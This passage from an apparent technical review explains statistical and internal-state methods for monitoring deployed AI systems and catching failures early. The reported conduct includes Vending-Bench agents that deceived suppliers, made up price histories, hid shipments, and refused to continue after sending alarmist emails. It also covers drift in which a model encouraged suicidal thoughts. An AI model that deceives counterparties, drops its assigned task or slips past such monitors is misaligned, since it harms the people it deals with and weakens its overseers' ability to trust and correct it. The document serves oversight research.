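Monitors can achieve the strict guarantee through *testing by betting*. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each case, bets that the system is failing. If the system is healthy, the odds are fair and the gambler's wealth cannot grow on average. A large fortune is therefore evidence of a failure.

In the running example, the gambler could bet so that their wealth doubles after an error and is multiplied by 0.947 after a correct answer. If the error rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1. If the error rate is 10%, the average is about 1.05. These multipliers are the likelihood ratios from CUSUM, so the logarithm of the wealth is CUSUM's score without the reset.

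The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100. If the system is healthy, the probability of this is at most 1%, by *Ville's inequality* (1939). Suppose many gamblers each stop on reaching 100. Their average wealth is still at most 1, because every bet was fair. If more than 1% of them reached 100, their wealth alone would raise the average above 1. This argument doesn't depend on how often engineers check the wealth, so they can check it after every case without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

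Bets may change over time, as long as the gambler fixes each one before seeing the next case. A program can therefore use recent errors to decide how much to bet, so engineers don't have to guess the new error rate in advance. If the failure is present from the start, the bet in the example reaches 100 after about ln 100 / 0.0207 ≈ 220 cases. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) applies the same formula to a classifier with an average gain of 0.05 per case and gets 92 cases. It also warns that the evidence stops accumulating if the classifier changes in a direction that the bet was not designed to detect.

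*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) compares betting with CUSUM and a close relative, the Shiryaev-Roberts method. Dubey and Huo simulated a service that returns a set of possible answers to each question and misses the correct one up to 10% of the time. They gave the two older methods the true miss rate after the change, and set their thresholds to raise a false alarm in at most 5% of healthy streams within 5,000 questions. When the healthy streams ran to 20,000 questions, the older methods raised a false alarm in 19% to 27% of them, and betting did in 3.6%.

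The betting monitor was less sensitive to small changes than the older methods. When the miss rate rose to 12.3%, it detected 60% of the failures within 5,000 questions, while they detected 92% to 94%. At miss rates of 14.6% and above, all the methods detected about 98%. The older methods used the new miss rate, which no real operator would know, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

### A sequential test for harmful shifts

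Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that raises an alarm only for harmful shifts. It relies on a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals for an unknown quantity, updated after each case. With a 95% confidence sequence, there is a 95% chance that every interval in the sequence contains the true value, however long the monitoring lasts. An ordinary 95% interval gives that guarantee only at one sample size fixed in advance. In their experiments, the best confidence sequences came from a betting method, in which each interval consists of the values that a gambler has not yet won much money by betting against.

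To set up the test, engineers first use labelled reference data to compute an upper bound on the model's old error rate. As new labels arrive, they update a lower bound on the current rate, and the monitor raises an alarm when

lower bound on current error rate > upper bound on old error rate + tolerance

For a total false-alarm limit of 5%, each bound can have a 2.5% chance of being wrong. The bounds make the test cautious. In one simulation with 1,000 labelled reference cases, the upper bound on the old error rate was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured rate. With a tolerance of five points, the lower bound on the new error rate had to be more than about 7.5 points above the measured old rate to trigger the alarm. More reference labels would shrink the 2.5-point gap, and more new labels would raise the lower bound faster.

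Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network to read handwritten digits, then tested it on distorted ones. They set a monitor to raise an alarm if the network's error rate rose by more than ten percentage points. Only moving the digits within the image consistently triggered the alarm, although people would barely notice that change. Other distortions that looked worse did little harm to the network's accuracy, and the monitor correctly raised no alarm.

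Some confidence sequences assume a constant error rate, so they do not apply when the shift is gradual. Others remain valid but track the average error rate since release, which rises slowly if the system made few errors for a long time before the shift. The test can use labels that arrive late or for only some cases, but it cannot work without any. To do without labels, Amoukou and colleagues used predicted errors instead.

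### Betting on ranks when there are no labels

Betting can also detect a change in the inputs or outputs themselves. The monitor first gives each case a score, such as the model's uncertainty, and compares it with the scores of normal reference cases. The *conformal p-value*, in the form given by Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, is

p = (number of reference scores at least as high as the new one + 1) / (number of reference scores + 1)

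If two of 99 reference scores are at least as high as the new one, p = 3/100. This calculation works for any distribution of scores, but it assumes that old and new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Daily or seasonal patterns violate that assumption.

Raising an alarm at every p-value below 0.05 would flag about one in twenty normal cases. A *conformal test martingale* instead tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets on the whole series of p-values. ("Martingale" is the mathematical term for wealth in a fair game.) In normal operation, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they start to cluster at one end, the gambler's wealth grows.

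In the classical version, each new case joins the comparison group after the monitor has ranked it. After a shift, the monitor is soon ranking new cases against other shifted cases, so they start to look normal. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) explains that this contamination is worst when the shift comes early. With 100 reference cases and an immediate shift, for example, shifted cases make up half of the comparison group after 100 new cases.

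The remedy is to keep the reference data fixed, but this creates a different problem. If the reference sample happens to contain unusually low scores, normal new cases will keep ranking too high, and a gambler could grow rich without any shift. A 2026 method by Shaer and colleagues therefore charges a fee on every bet. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, write the multiplier for a bet of size η as

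1 + κ × [η(p − ½) − |η|ε]

Here κ is a constant that keeps the multiplier between 0 and 2, and ε is the margin of error of the reference sample. With 1,000 reference cases and 95% confidence, a standard formula gives ε ≈ 0.043. The average p-value must then differ from one half by more than 0.043 before the multiplier exceeds 1 on average. With 100 reference cases, the margin is 0.136, so the monitor misses moderate shifts no matter how long it runs. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* avoids the approximation by deriving the exact distribution of each new rank given the earlier ones.

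Like any test for shifts, these monitors also raise alarms about harmless changes. Dubey and Huo altered the scores in three ways that did not change any of the misses. A conformal test martingale raised an alarm on 14%, 96% and 97% of the streams, while their own monitor, which bets on labelled misses, did so on 0.3%.

### Why late shifts take longer to detect

A gambler who keeps betting against a healthy system usually loses. In the running example, the logarithm of the wealth falls by 0.0167 per case, so after 1,000 healthy cases less than a ten-millionth of the original wealth is left. When the model then fails, the gambler has to win all of that back before the wealth can reach 100. Smaller bets slow the losses, but also the gains after the failure.

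Liu and colleagues solve this by dividing the initial wealth among many gamblers, one for each possible moment of change. Each holds their share in cash until that moment, then starts betting. The gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing and only has to make up for starting with a small share. The strict guarantee still holds because the shares add up to 1. The share for a gambler who starts at case s is roughly proportional to 1/(s ln² s), which shrinks about as slowly as it can while the total stays finite.

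The table applies this idea to the running example, in which the error rate rises from 5% to 10%. The delays are approximate and assume that every method is given the new rate. CUSUM has a weaker guarantee than the other two methods. It guarantees an average of at least 10,000 cases between false alarms, while the others limit the chance of ever raising one to 1%.

| Healthy cases before the change | CUSUM | One gambler from the start | A gambler for each possible start |
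|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 220 | 270 |
| 1,000 | 450 | 1,030 | 760 |
| 10,000 | 450 | 8,300 | 900 |

Liu and colleagues tested their method on simulated numbers and on photographs that they suddenly replaced with heavily corrupted ones, such as blurred images. They compared it with Shaer and colleagues' fixed-reference monitor, with a 5% limit on false alarms. In one of the simulations, the fixed-reference monitor took a median of 24 cases to detect an immediate shift, but 216 to detect one that came after 4,000 normal cases. Liu and colleagues' method was 2.0 to 4.2 times faster when the shift came after 4,000 simulated cases, and 3.4 to 5.3 times faster when it came after 8,000 photographs. For example, with 1,000 reference photographs, it detected the shift after 51 cases, while the fixed-reference monitor took 245.

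The shifts were mostly abrupt and strong. The theory covers only changes to a new, constant distribution, although the method also worked on gradual drift in simulations. The method can't detect a shift that leaves the chosen score unchanged.

Some slowing is unavoidable under the strict guarantee. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any monitor and any large number t, there is a moment of change between t and 2t for which the expected delay is at least of the order of

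ln(t/α) / KL divergence

where α is the limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. This holds even if the monitor knows exactly what healthy and failing data look like. The reason is that the monitor has to spread a fixed allowance for false alarms over an endless future. As time passes, less of the allowance remains for each new moment, so an alarm requires stronger evidence. In the running example, the expression gives about 670 cases after 10,000 healthy ones, not far below the 900 in the table.

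Bhattacharyya and Ramdas independently reached the same conclusion. They show that the delay of standard conformal monitors can grow in proportion to the time before the shift, and they construct monitors whose delay grows only with the logarithm of that time. In their simulation of very late shifts, restarting made detection up to about 350 times faster. CUSUM avoids this growth because its guarantee allows false alarms at a steady rate.

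### A test on safety classifiers

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, June 2026, since corrected by the author) tested several of these methods on safety classifiers, which are models that decide whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of another kind, such as reworded harmful requests or known attempts to get around a chatbot's rules. The main monitor used the KS statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 classifier scores with a fixed reference.

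The monitor raised an alarm on all 800 streams, but 106 of these detections were unsound because the alarm came before the new prompts arrived or the monitor also raised one on a matching stream without new prompts. The remaining 86.8% were sound. The average delay was 40 prompts with the shorter window. Most of the new prompts were harmful and the old ones were not, so the test shows that the monitor can detect a change in traffic, but not that it can detect a classifier becoming less accurate.

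The monitor raised false alarms on 2.0% to 9.5% of the control streams, depending on the classifier. Leong set the thresholds by running the monitor on 50 normal streams, so there is no guarantee for longer ones. Leong also tried a betting monitor that runs 50 bets at once, each with a different starting point. For each classifier, it raised false alarms on at most 1% of 200 normal streams, but it detected only 57% to 77% of the shifts for the two larger classifiers.

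The betting monitor had a nominal false-alarm limit of 5%, but Leong says this limit is unproven. Ville's inequality requires each bet to be fair given everything that came before, and Leong did not prove that the bets are fair when the p-values reuse one fixed reference set. Even if they were, the calculation would cover only 50 steps, and the test streams were much longer. The normal streams were also drawn from the same 500 scores used as the reference, so the low false-alarm rate may not carry over to new prompts.

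When Leong added harmless prompts from other sources, including programming and creative writing, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

CUSUM had looked promising for detecting small, lasting changes. In a simulation in which 12% of the scores came from harmful prompts, it needed 88 cases to detect the shift, while the KS monitor needed 1,421 and detected only 55% of the shifts. But on the mixed traffic, CUSUM raised a false alarm on every normal stream in one experiment and on only 6.6% of them in another. Leong could not reconcile the two results.

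### How many clean cases show that failures are rare

Some failures are so rare that monitors see few or none of them. Suppose a system is acceptable only if it fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. If it failed at exactly that rate, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent cases would be 0.9999ⁿ. This falls to 5% at n = 29,956, so about 30,000 clean cases are needed to be 95% sure that the rate is below the limit. In general,

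clean cases needed ≈ 3 / highest acceptable failure rate

Someone has to check all of these cases. If staff review a random 1% of the system's answers, the system must produce three million answers before they have reviewed 30,000. The cases must also resemble the ones the system will handle later. Staff would learn little from 30,000 routine requests about how an agent behaves when a tool returns an error.

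The same arithmetic applies to tests of monitors. One of Leong's betting monitors raised no false alarm on 40 normal streams, but that result is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 8.8%. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, Leong would have needed about 300 normal streams without a false alarm.

Detecting that a rare failure has become more common can take even longer than ruling the failure out. If the rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000, CUSUM with h = 9.21 needs about 240,000 labelled cases to detect the change, and the system fails about 48 times in those cases. Detecting a tenfold increase takes about 6,600 cases, including about seven failures. If a single failure can do lasting damage, counting failures is too slow, and the warning has to come from signals that appear before the damage.

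## Signals from the model itself

A model's confidence, its consistency when asked the same thing again, and its internal states can provide evidence about a single answer or action before anyone knows the outcome.

### Confidence and the option not to answer

A classifier's probabilities, or the confidence a language model states in words, are *calibrated* if they match how often the answers are right, so that 80% of answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Confidence helps to estimate accuracy over many cases, and it can also let a system abstain from a single case, for example by passing the question to a person.

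Suppose a wrong answer costs ten times as much as abstaining. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of an error is below one in ten. In general, the system should answer if

confidence > 1 − cost of abstaining / cost of a wrong answer

which is 90% here. The rule fails if the confidence is inflated. If answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right only 80% of the time, each of them costs 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, twice as much as abstaining. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats abstention as a decision whose value depends on both the calibration and the task.

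Engineers can correct for inflated confidence by using labelled cases to find the confidence level above which enough answers are right. The model's confidence doesn't have to be calibrated for this to work, but it must tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Some of this ranking ability remains even on very hard problems. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. The model then attempted the 87 that passed an audit. Its stated probabilities separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.714, even though it had already left out problems it gave itself less than a 50% chance of settling.

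Calibration also varies between models, and accuracy does not reliably predict it. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 leading language models and computed each model's Brier score, the average squared gap between its confidence and the result. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. An abstention threshold that suits one model may therefore be wrong for its replacement.

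Confidence is particularly unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, because a model can extend a learned pattern beyond its training data. Suppose a model has learned from patients with temperatures between 36 and 40 °C that the log-odds of an infection equal the temperature minus 38. At 40 °C it gives a probability of 88%. If a broken thermometer reports 45 °C, the same formula gives 99.9%. A classifier with a fixed list of diagnoses must also assign probabilities that add up to 100% over that list, even when the patient has a disease that is not on it. An abstention threshold catches inputs that lie between two known answers, but it can miss inputs unlike anything in the training data.

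### Asking several times

Even measuring a language model's confidence is difficult, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. The probability of one answer may be split among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", so the model can look unsure of the answer when only the wording is uncertain. *Semantic entropy* measures uncertainty about meaning instead. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested it on the models of the time.

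The method starts by sampling several answers to the same question, usually ten. A second model then compares them in pairs and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The last step computes the entropy of the groups. In the simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) also uses, the probability pₖ of group k is its share of the answers, and

semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

One of Farquhar and colleagues' examples is the question of which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answered G12D instead. Here are four possible results with ten samples:

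| Answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 × G12C (right) | 0 |
| 6 × G12C, 3 × G12D, 1 × another protein | 0.90 |
| 10 different proteins | 2.30 |
| 10 × G12D (wrong) | 0 |

The value in the second row is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 ≈ 0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would abstain in the second and third cases.

It would answer in the last case, where every sample contains the same error. The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so ten identical wrong answers get the same score as ten identical right ones. Even if a model gives the same wrong answer only 95% of the time, all ten samples will agree on it in 60% of attempts, and the error will go undetected. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 samples and the model's main answer all have the same wrong meaning. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) gives a medical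 example in which two versions of Llama 3 make the same mistake, but only the version trained to follow instructions repeats it consistently. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic ones like these, and that the method will not catch them.

Semantic entropy is suited to what Farquhar and colleagues call *confabulations*, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They nevertheless tested it on wrong answers of every kind, across 30 combinations of models and question sets:

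| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| The model's own estimate that its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on internal states | 0.687 |

The trained classifier did even worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets, whereas semantic entropy needs no training examples. The weak point of semantic entropy is how it groups answers by meaning. When a model gave the launch of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method counted these as two meanings and raised a false alarm.

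A long answer needs an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can differ just by covering different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had a model split each biography into single claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to every question and averaged the entropy across each claim's questions.

### Cheaper and sharper versions

Generating ten answers for every question is slow and expensive. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) detect hallucinations from a single answer. At each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain the model is. Their score combines the average entropy over the answer with the highest entropy at any token, after comparing both with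 a reference distribution. The maximum matters because one uncertain token, such as a digit in a date, can have little effect on the average over a long sentence. On eight question sets and ten models, they found no statistically significant difference in performance between this score and methods that sample many answers. The score requires token probabilities, which not every provider supplies.

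*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases where semantic entropy is uninformative. A language model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each possible token and converts the logits into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 2 and 0 give the same probabilities (88% and 12%) as logits of 12 and 10. Like semantic entropy, Semantic Energy groups answers by meaning, but it scores the groups with the raw logits, and it detected errors better on several benchmarks. It can give different scores to two unanimous sets of answers, which semantic entropy cannot, but it will still miss a repeated error whose logits look like those of a correct answer.

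For long texts, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains detectors to classify individual entities, such as names, as supported or made up. A reader can then check one doubtful name instead of rejecting the whole answer.

### Scoring a robot's every move

A robot's monitor has to judge each moment quickly as it comes, because the robot cannot try an action ten times and compare the results. *SAFE* (2025) does this for OpenVLA and other robot models known as *vision-language-action models*. These models often succeed in 80% to 90% of attempts at tasks they were trained on, but in only 30% to 60% of attempts at new ones.

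At each step, SAFE reads the internal state from the model's last layer, and a small network converts it into a number between 0 and 1. In one version, the failure score is the running total of these numbers, so it climbs faster when a run is going badly. To train the network, the researchers only had to label whole runs as successes or failures, not mark when something went wrong. The approach depends on failures in different tasks producing similar internal states, which they clearly did in one simulated benchmark. When a robot dropped a pot, for example, its internal state moved into a region that failed runs of other tasks also occupied.

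*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs because a robot can fail in too many ways to collect examples of them all. Its best score uses the robot's observations, which are its joint positions and a compressed form of its camera images. A network learns to turn observations from successful runs into ordinary random noise. It turns unfamiliar observations into noise with unusually large values, and the sum of the squares of these values is the failure score.

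### A threshold that changes with time

A score that is normal at the end of a task may be alarming at the start, so both detectors use a threshold that varies over time. They set it by *conformal calibration*, which derives a threshold from the scores of past successful runs. Xu and colleagues split these runs into two groups. The first group provides the average score μₜ at each time t and a typical spread sₜ around it. For each run in the second group, a program finds the moment at which the score rose furthest above the average, measured in spreads. If the allowed false-alarm rate is 5%, it picks the value h that about 95% of these runs never exceeded. The monitor then raises an alarm when

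score at time t > μₜ + h × sₜ

Suppose h is 2.4. If the average score is 1.0 at step 50 with a spread of 0.2, the threshold there is 1.48. If the average is 3.0 at step 200 with a spread of 0.5, the threshold is 4.2. A score of 2 would raise an alarm at step 50 but not at step 200. Because h comes from the highest point of each run, the 5% limit covers a whole run rather than a single step. The limit holds only if new successful runs resemble the ones used to set h.

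Xu and colleagues measured the benefit of a time-varying threshold by adding one to STAC, an older detector that compares a robot's successive plans. In one simulated task, a robot had to place a square nut on a peg. Successful runs took 151 steps on average. With its original fixed threshold, STAC raised its alarm after 352 steps on average, too late to be useful. With the varying threshold, it raised the alarm after 119. Alarms came earlier in all eight settings they tried, but in three of them STAC misclassified a larger share of whole runs.

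### How early the robot alarms came

FAIL-Detect's alarms often coincided with a visible mishap, such as the nut slipping from the gripper. An alarm at that point can stop the robot from continuing without the nut, but it comes too late to prevent the drop. Xu and colleagues measured accuracy by averaging the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. Accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots that folded towels and wiped up spills. These figures use whichever score worked best in each setting, so a user who has to choose one in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

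False alarms rose sharply when conditions changed. The researchers crumpled the towel before the robot started, put a spatula beside it, or swapped a white towel for a green one. With thresholds from the familiar setting, most of the scores then flagged many successful runs, and in some tests nearly all of them. The robot often moved more slowly and jerkily in these runs, so the scores had detected a real difference, but it still finished the task. Setting new thresholds from successful runs in the changed setting helped, but someone has to collect those runs first.

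SAFE's results show a similar weakness. The table gives the AUROC of the version with a running total:

| | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation (average of four benchmarks) | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Real robot arm | 0.87 | 0.64 |

In one of the simulators, failed runs always last until the time limit while successful ones end early, so a detector could have identified every failure from elapsed time alone. The researchers therefore compared all runs of a task at the same elapsed time. Simple confidence measures borrowed from language models scored only 0.54 to 0.62 on new simulated tasks.

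In one simulated setting, with an allowed false-alarm rate of 15%, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. Nothing had gone wrong by then, so these alarms were predictions, perhaps possible because some tasks or starting positions were harder. Alarms this early would give an operator the whole run to step in. However, in this setting and two of the other four, successful runs triggered more false alarms than the chosen rate allowed. The researchers attribute the excess to applying thresholds from familiar tasks to new ones.

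Measuring the delay also requires a time of failure, which isn't obvious when a robot keeps missing an object. For SAFE, annotators marked when they would have taken control. *FailureSpot* (2026), a successor, uses frame-by-frame labels marking when the robot first clearly departs from its task. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses the excess of false alarms by adding deliberately altered conditions to the detector's training and calibration.

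### Finding a direction for a character trait

SAFE uses examples of failure to learn which internal states are a bad sign. To detect a character trait in a language model, researchers can instead start from a description of the trait. *Persona vectors*, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, represent a trait such as sycophancy as a direction in the model's internal states. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents them as a tool for monitoring and changing a model's character.

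*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) shows the procedure for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. The model answers the same questions under two opposite instructions, one to be altruistic and one not to be. Another model rates every answer from 0 to 100 for altruism, and the researchers keep only the pairs in which the first answer scores at least 50 and the second less. They average the internal states over the words of each answer, and then

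persona vector = average state with the trait − average state without it

A real internal state has thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the average state is (4, 5) with the trait and (1, 1) without it, the vector is the difference, (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Dividing by the length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). For a new answer with the state (2, 3), a monitor computes 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. The average state without the trait gives 1.4 and the average with it gives 6.4, so the new answer is 44% of the way from the first to the second.

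### Drift during training

Developers can follow such positions while they fine-tune a model (train it further on new examples). This matters because fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, in four small open models.

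Every ten training steps, the researchers gave the model 115 neutral prompts and recorded how far its average internal state had moved along each of seven persona vectors since the start. A statistical model, fitted to earlier training runs with known results, used these seven measurements to estimate the percentage of answers that would be misaligned. An estimate above 6% raised an alarm. On three new sets of training data, this monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms on 251 safe ones. A monitor using only the persona vector for "evil" missed 8 and raised 64 false alarms. A monitor using seven random directions missed 44% of the dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of traits made a difference.

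The alarms were accurate but seldom early. In 24 training runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the answers visibly worsened in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. On average, it came 0.4 training steps ahead. The record looks slightly better given that all five false alarms occurred in runs that later became dangerous. Nghiem and colleagues see the monitor mainly as a low-compute way for developers to decide when to run a full test of the model's behaviour.

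When only a small share of the training data is harmful, a model may drift internally before its answers visibly change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a claim by the developer of CANARY, another internal monitor, that training data with less than 7.5% harmful content leaves no visible trace in a model's answers. The paper also notes that no null test, which would show how often a method detects drift when there is none, has been reported for any of the internal methods it reviews, including CANARY.

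### Drift during a conversation

A model's character can also change within a single conversation, without any training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's internal state that shows how far the model has moved from its usual role as a helpful assistant. They instructed three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, to play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each character. The axis is the model's average internal state as the normal assistant minus its average over all the characters. It closely matches the direction in which the characters differ most, which suggests that resemblance to the assistant is a major feature of how these models represent characters.

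To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI. *ContextEcho* (2026), however, found that drift was common in much longer programming sessions, one of them with 1,242 turns. It tested 23 models and judged their character from their answers to probe questions. The size of the drift depended heavily on the model, and it often began early instead of building up gradually.

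In Lu and colleagues' conversations, too, the change was not always gradual. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B played a broker of inside information and answered every unethical request. After several ordinary how-to questions, its position returned to normal, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated attempts. A monitor based on the axis may therefore respond partly to the subject of the conversation, so a sad but harmless exchange could trigger a false alarm.

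### Does the drift come before the harm?

Lu and colleagues tested this with two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model played one of the 275 characters and answered an innocent question. In the second, it received a harmful request, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. They paired each of 2,750 first turns with 440 harmful requests. The further the model was from the assistant in the first turn, the more often it complied in the second, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

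The signal was present one turn before the harmful answer, but it was weak: the correlation accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in how often the model complied. Distance from the assistant persona is also not harmful in itself. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from it, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The more dependable finding is that models close to the assistant persona very rarely complied, so a monitor could use the axis to decide which conversations don't need closer review.

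The experiment created the distance by assigning characters, and natural drift may work differently. The only evidence on natural drift comes from case studies. In one, Llama 3.3 70B moved slowly away from the assistant persona while a simulated user grew more isolated, and the model ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. Nobody has yet reported how often an alarm based on the axis would come in time in such conversations, or how many harmless conversations it would interrupt.

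There is better evidence that the axis influences behaviour rather than merely accompanying it. Lu and colleagues kept two of the models within a set distance of the assistant by correcting their internal states as they wrote. This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% when the models were given instructions designed to draw them into harmful characters, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

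### Where the signals are missing or weak

Most people who use a model cannot see its internal activations. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) names this as the main limitation of persona vectors for users of coding agents, who typically reach the model through a company's service. The company can read them, while users can still sample several answers and compare them. The studies of drift also used open models much smaller and less capable than the strongest models, and Lu and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering.

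A direction or threshold that works for one model may fail for another. When Nghiem and colleagues applied their monitor to a larger Qwen model without adjusting it, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. After they refitted it on labelled training runs of that model, it missed 16%. Refitting did not fix the monitor for models that were already misaligned when monitoring began, because it measures change from the starting point. Harmless training can also move a model a long way. In one test, training on harmless advice about extreme sports moved Llama 72% as far as training on dangerous advice did, and only the pattern across the seven directions distinguished the two. A model that conceals its aims may also weaken these signals, which Nghiem and colleagues leave to future work.

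## Warning while an agent is still working

An agent can send an email or spend money long before its task ends, so an alarm at the end of the run may come too late. A monitor that works during the run must either let the agent continue or raise an alarm after every step, using only the steps so far. At that point it's still uncertain whether the run will fail, and the agent may correct a bad step a moment later. Checking after every step also gives the monitor many chances to be wrong.

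### A long run that derails

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests language models by having them run a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders goods from suppliers by email and tells a second agent to fill the machine. Each task is easy, but a run can last 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the models tested, with an average final net worth of $2,218 over five runs, but in its shortest run it never managed to stock the machine.

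The trouble began with a delivery. The agent assumed on the morning of the delivery date that its goods had arrived, although they were due later that day, and so the second agent found nothing to put in the machine. Checking again later would have solved the problem. Instead, the run went like this:

| Message | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 190 | Searched the web for emergency contacts |
| 193 | Emailed an "executive team" about a critical system failure |
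| 245 | Announced that the business was closing |
| 311 | Complained that the $2 fee was still leaving its account |
| 359 | Reported a financial crime to the FBI |
| 391 | Refused to continue |
| 1,076 | Sent an empty message, the last of the run |

An alarm at message 190 would have come three messages before the email to the executives and 169 before the one to the FBI. By the agent's own count at message 411, it had lost only $24 in fees. It lost more in sales it never made, and an operator watching the cash balance could easily have missed that loss.

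Most of the models that derailed made the same mistake about deliveries, and they rarely recovered. In one exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed, but more than 800 messages later it noticed the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales. Backlund and Petersson also checked whether the models failed because their memory was full, which would have been easy to monitor, but found almost no relationship. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before.

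Newer models do much better. On the leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra turns $500 into an average of $15,515 in a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's overview of the benchmark, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*, this version is harder, with adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000.

An agent can also depart from its intended behaviour while making money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes three models that earned averages of $9,235 to $14,428 and all deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A monitor that learned from profitable runs would treat such behaviour as normal, even if the agents were meant to deal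 honestly.

### Training on the step where a run goes wrong

In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to read a run after every step and output "continue" or "alarm". Each alarm also includes the decisive step, the agent responsible and the reason.

The training and test data consist of 2,272 runs by teams of agents on mathematics, programming and web research, with an average length of 11.5 steps. Of these, 1,158 succeeded and 1,114 failed. About two thirds of the failures are artificial. The researchers rewrote one step of a successful run to include a mistake, and kept the result only if the run then failed. In the remaining failures, the agents went wrong on their own. GPT-5.4 proposed candidates for the decisive step in five separate calls, then checked each candidate in three more. A candidate had to pass at least two of the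 three checks.

In the first of two training stages, the model learns from pairs of histories that differ by a single step. If step 9 is decisive, the right verdict is "continue" after steps 1 to 8 and "alarm, step 9" after steps 1 to 9. Training makes the right verdict more likely relative to wrong ones, so the model has to learn what about step 9 changes the verdict.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model earns 1 point for a correct "continue" and loses 1 point for choosing the wrong verdict. For a correct alarm, it earns

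w × exp(−(named step − decisive step)² / 2σ²) + (1 − w) × score for naming the agent

The exponential is 1 if the model predicts the right step and falls towards 0 as the predicted step gets further from it, so a near miss still gets partial credit. The number w sets how much the step counts relative to the agent.

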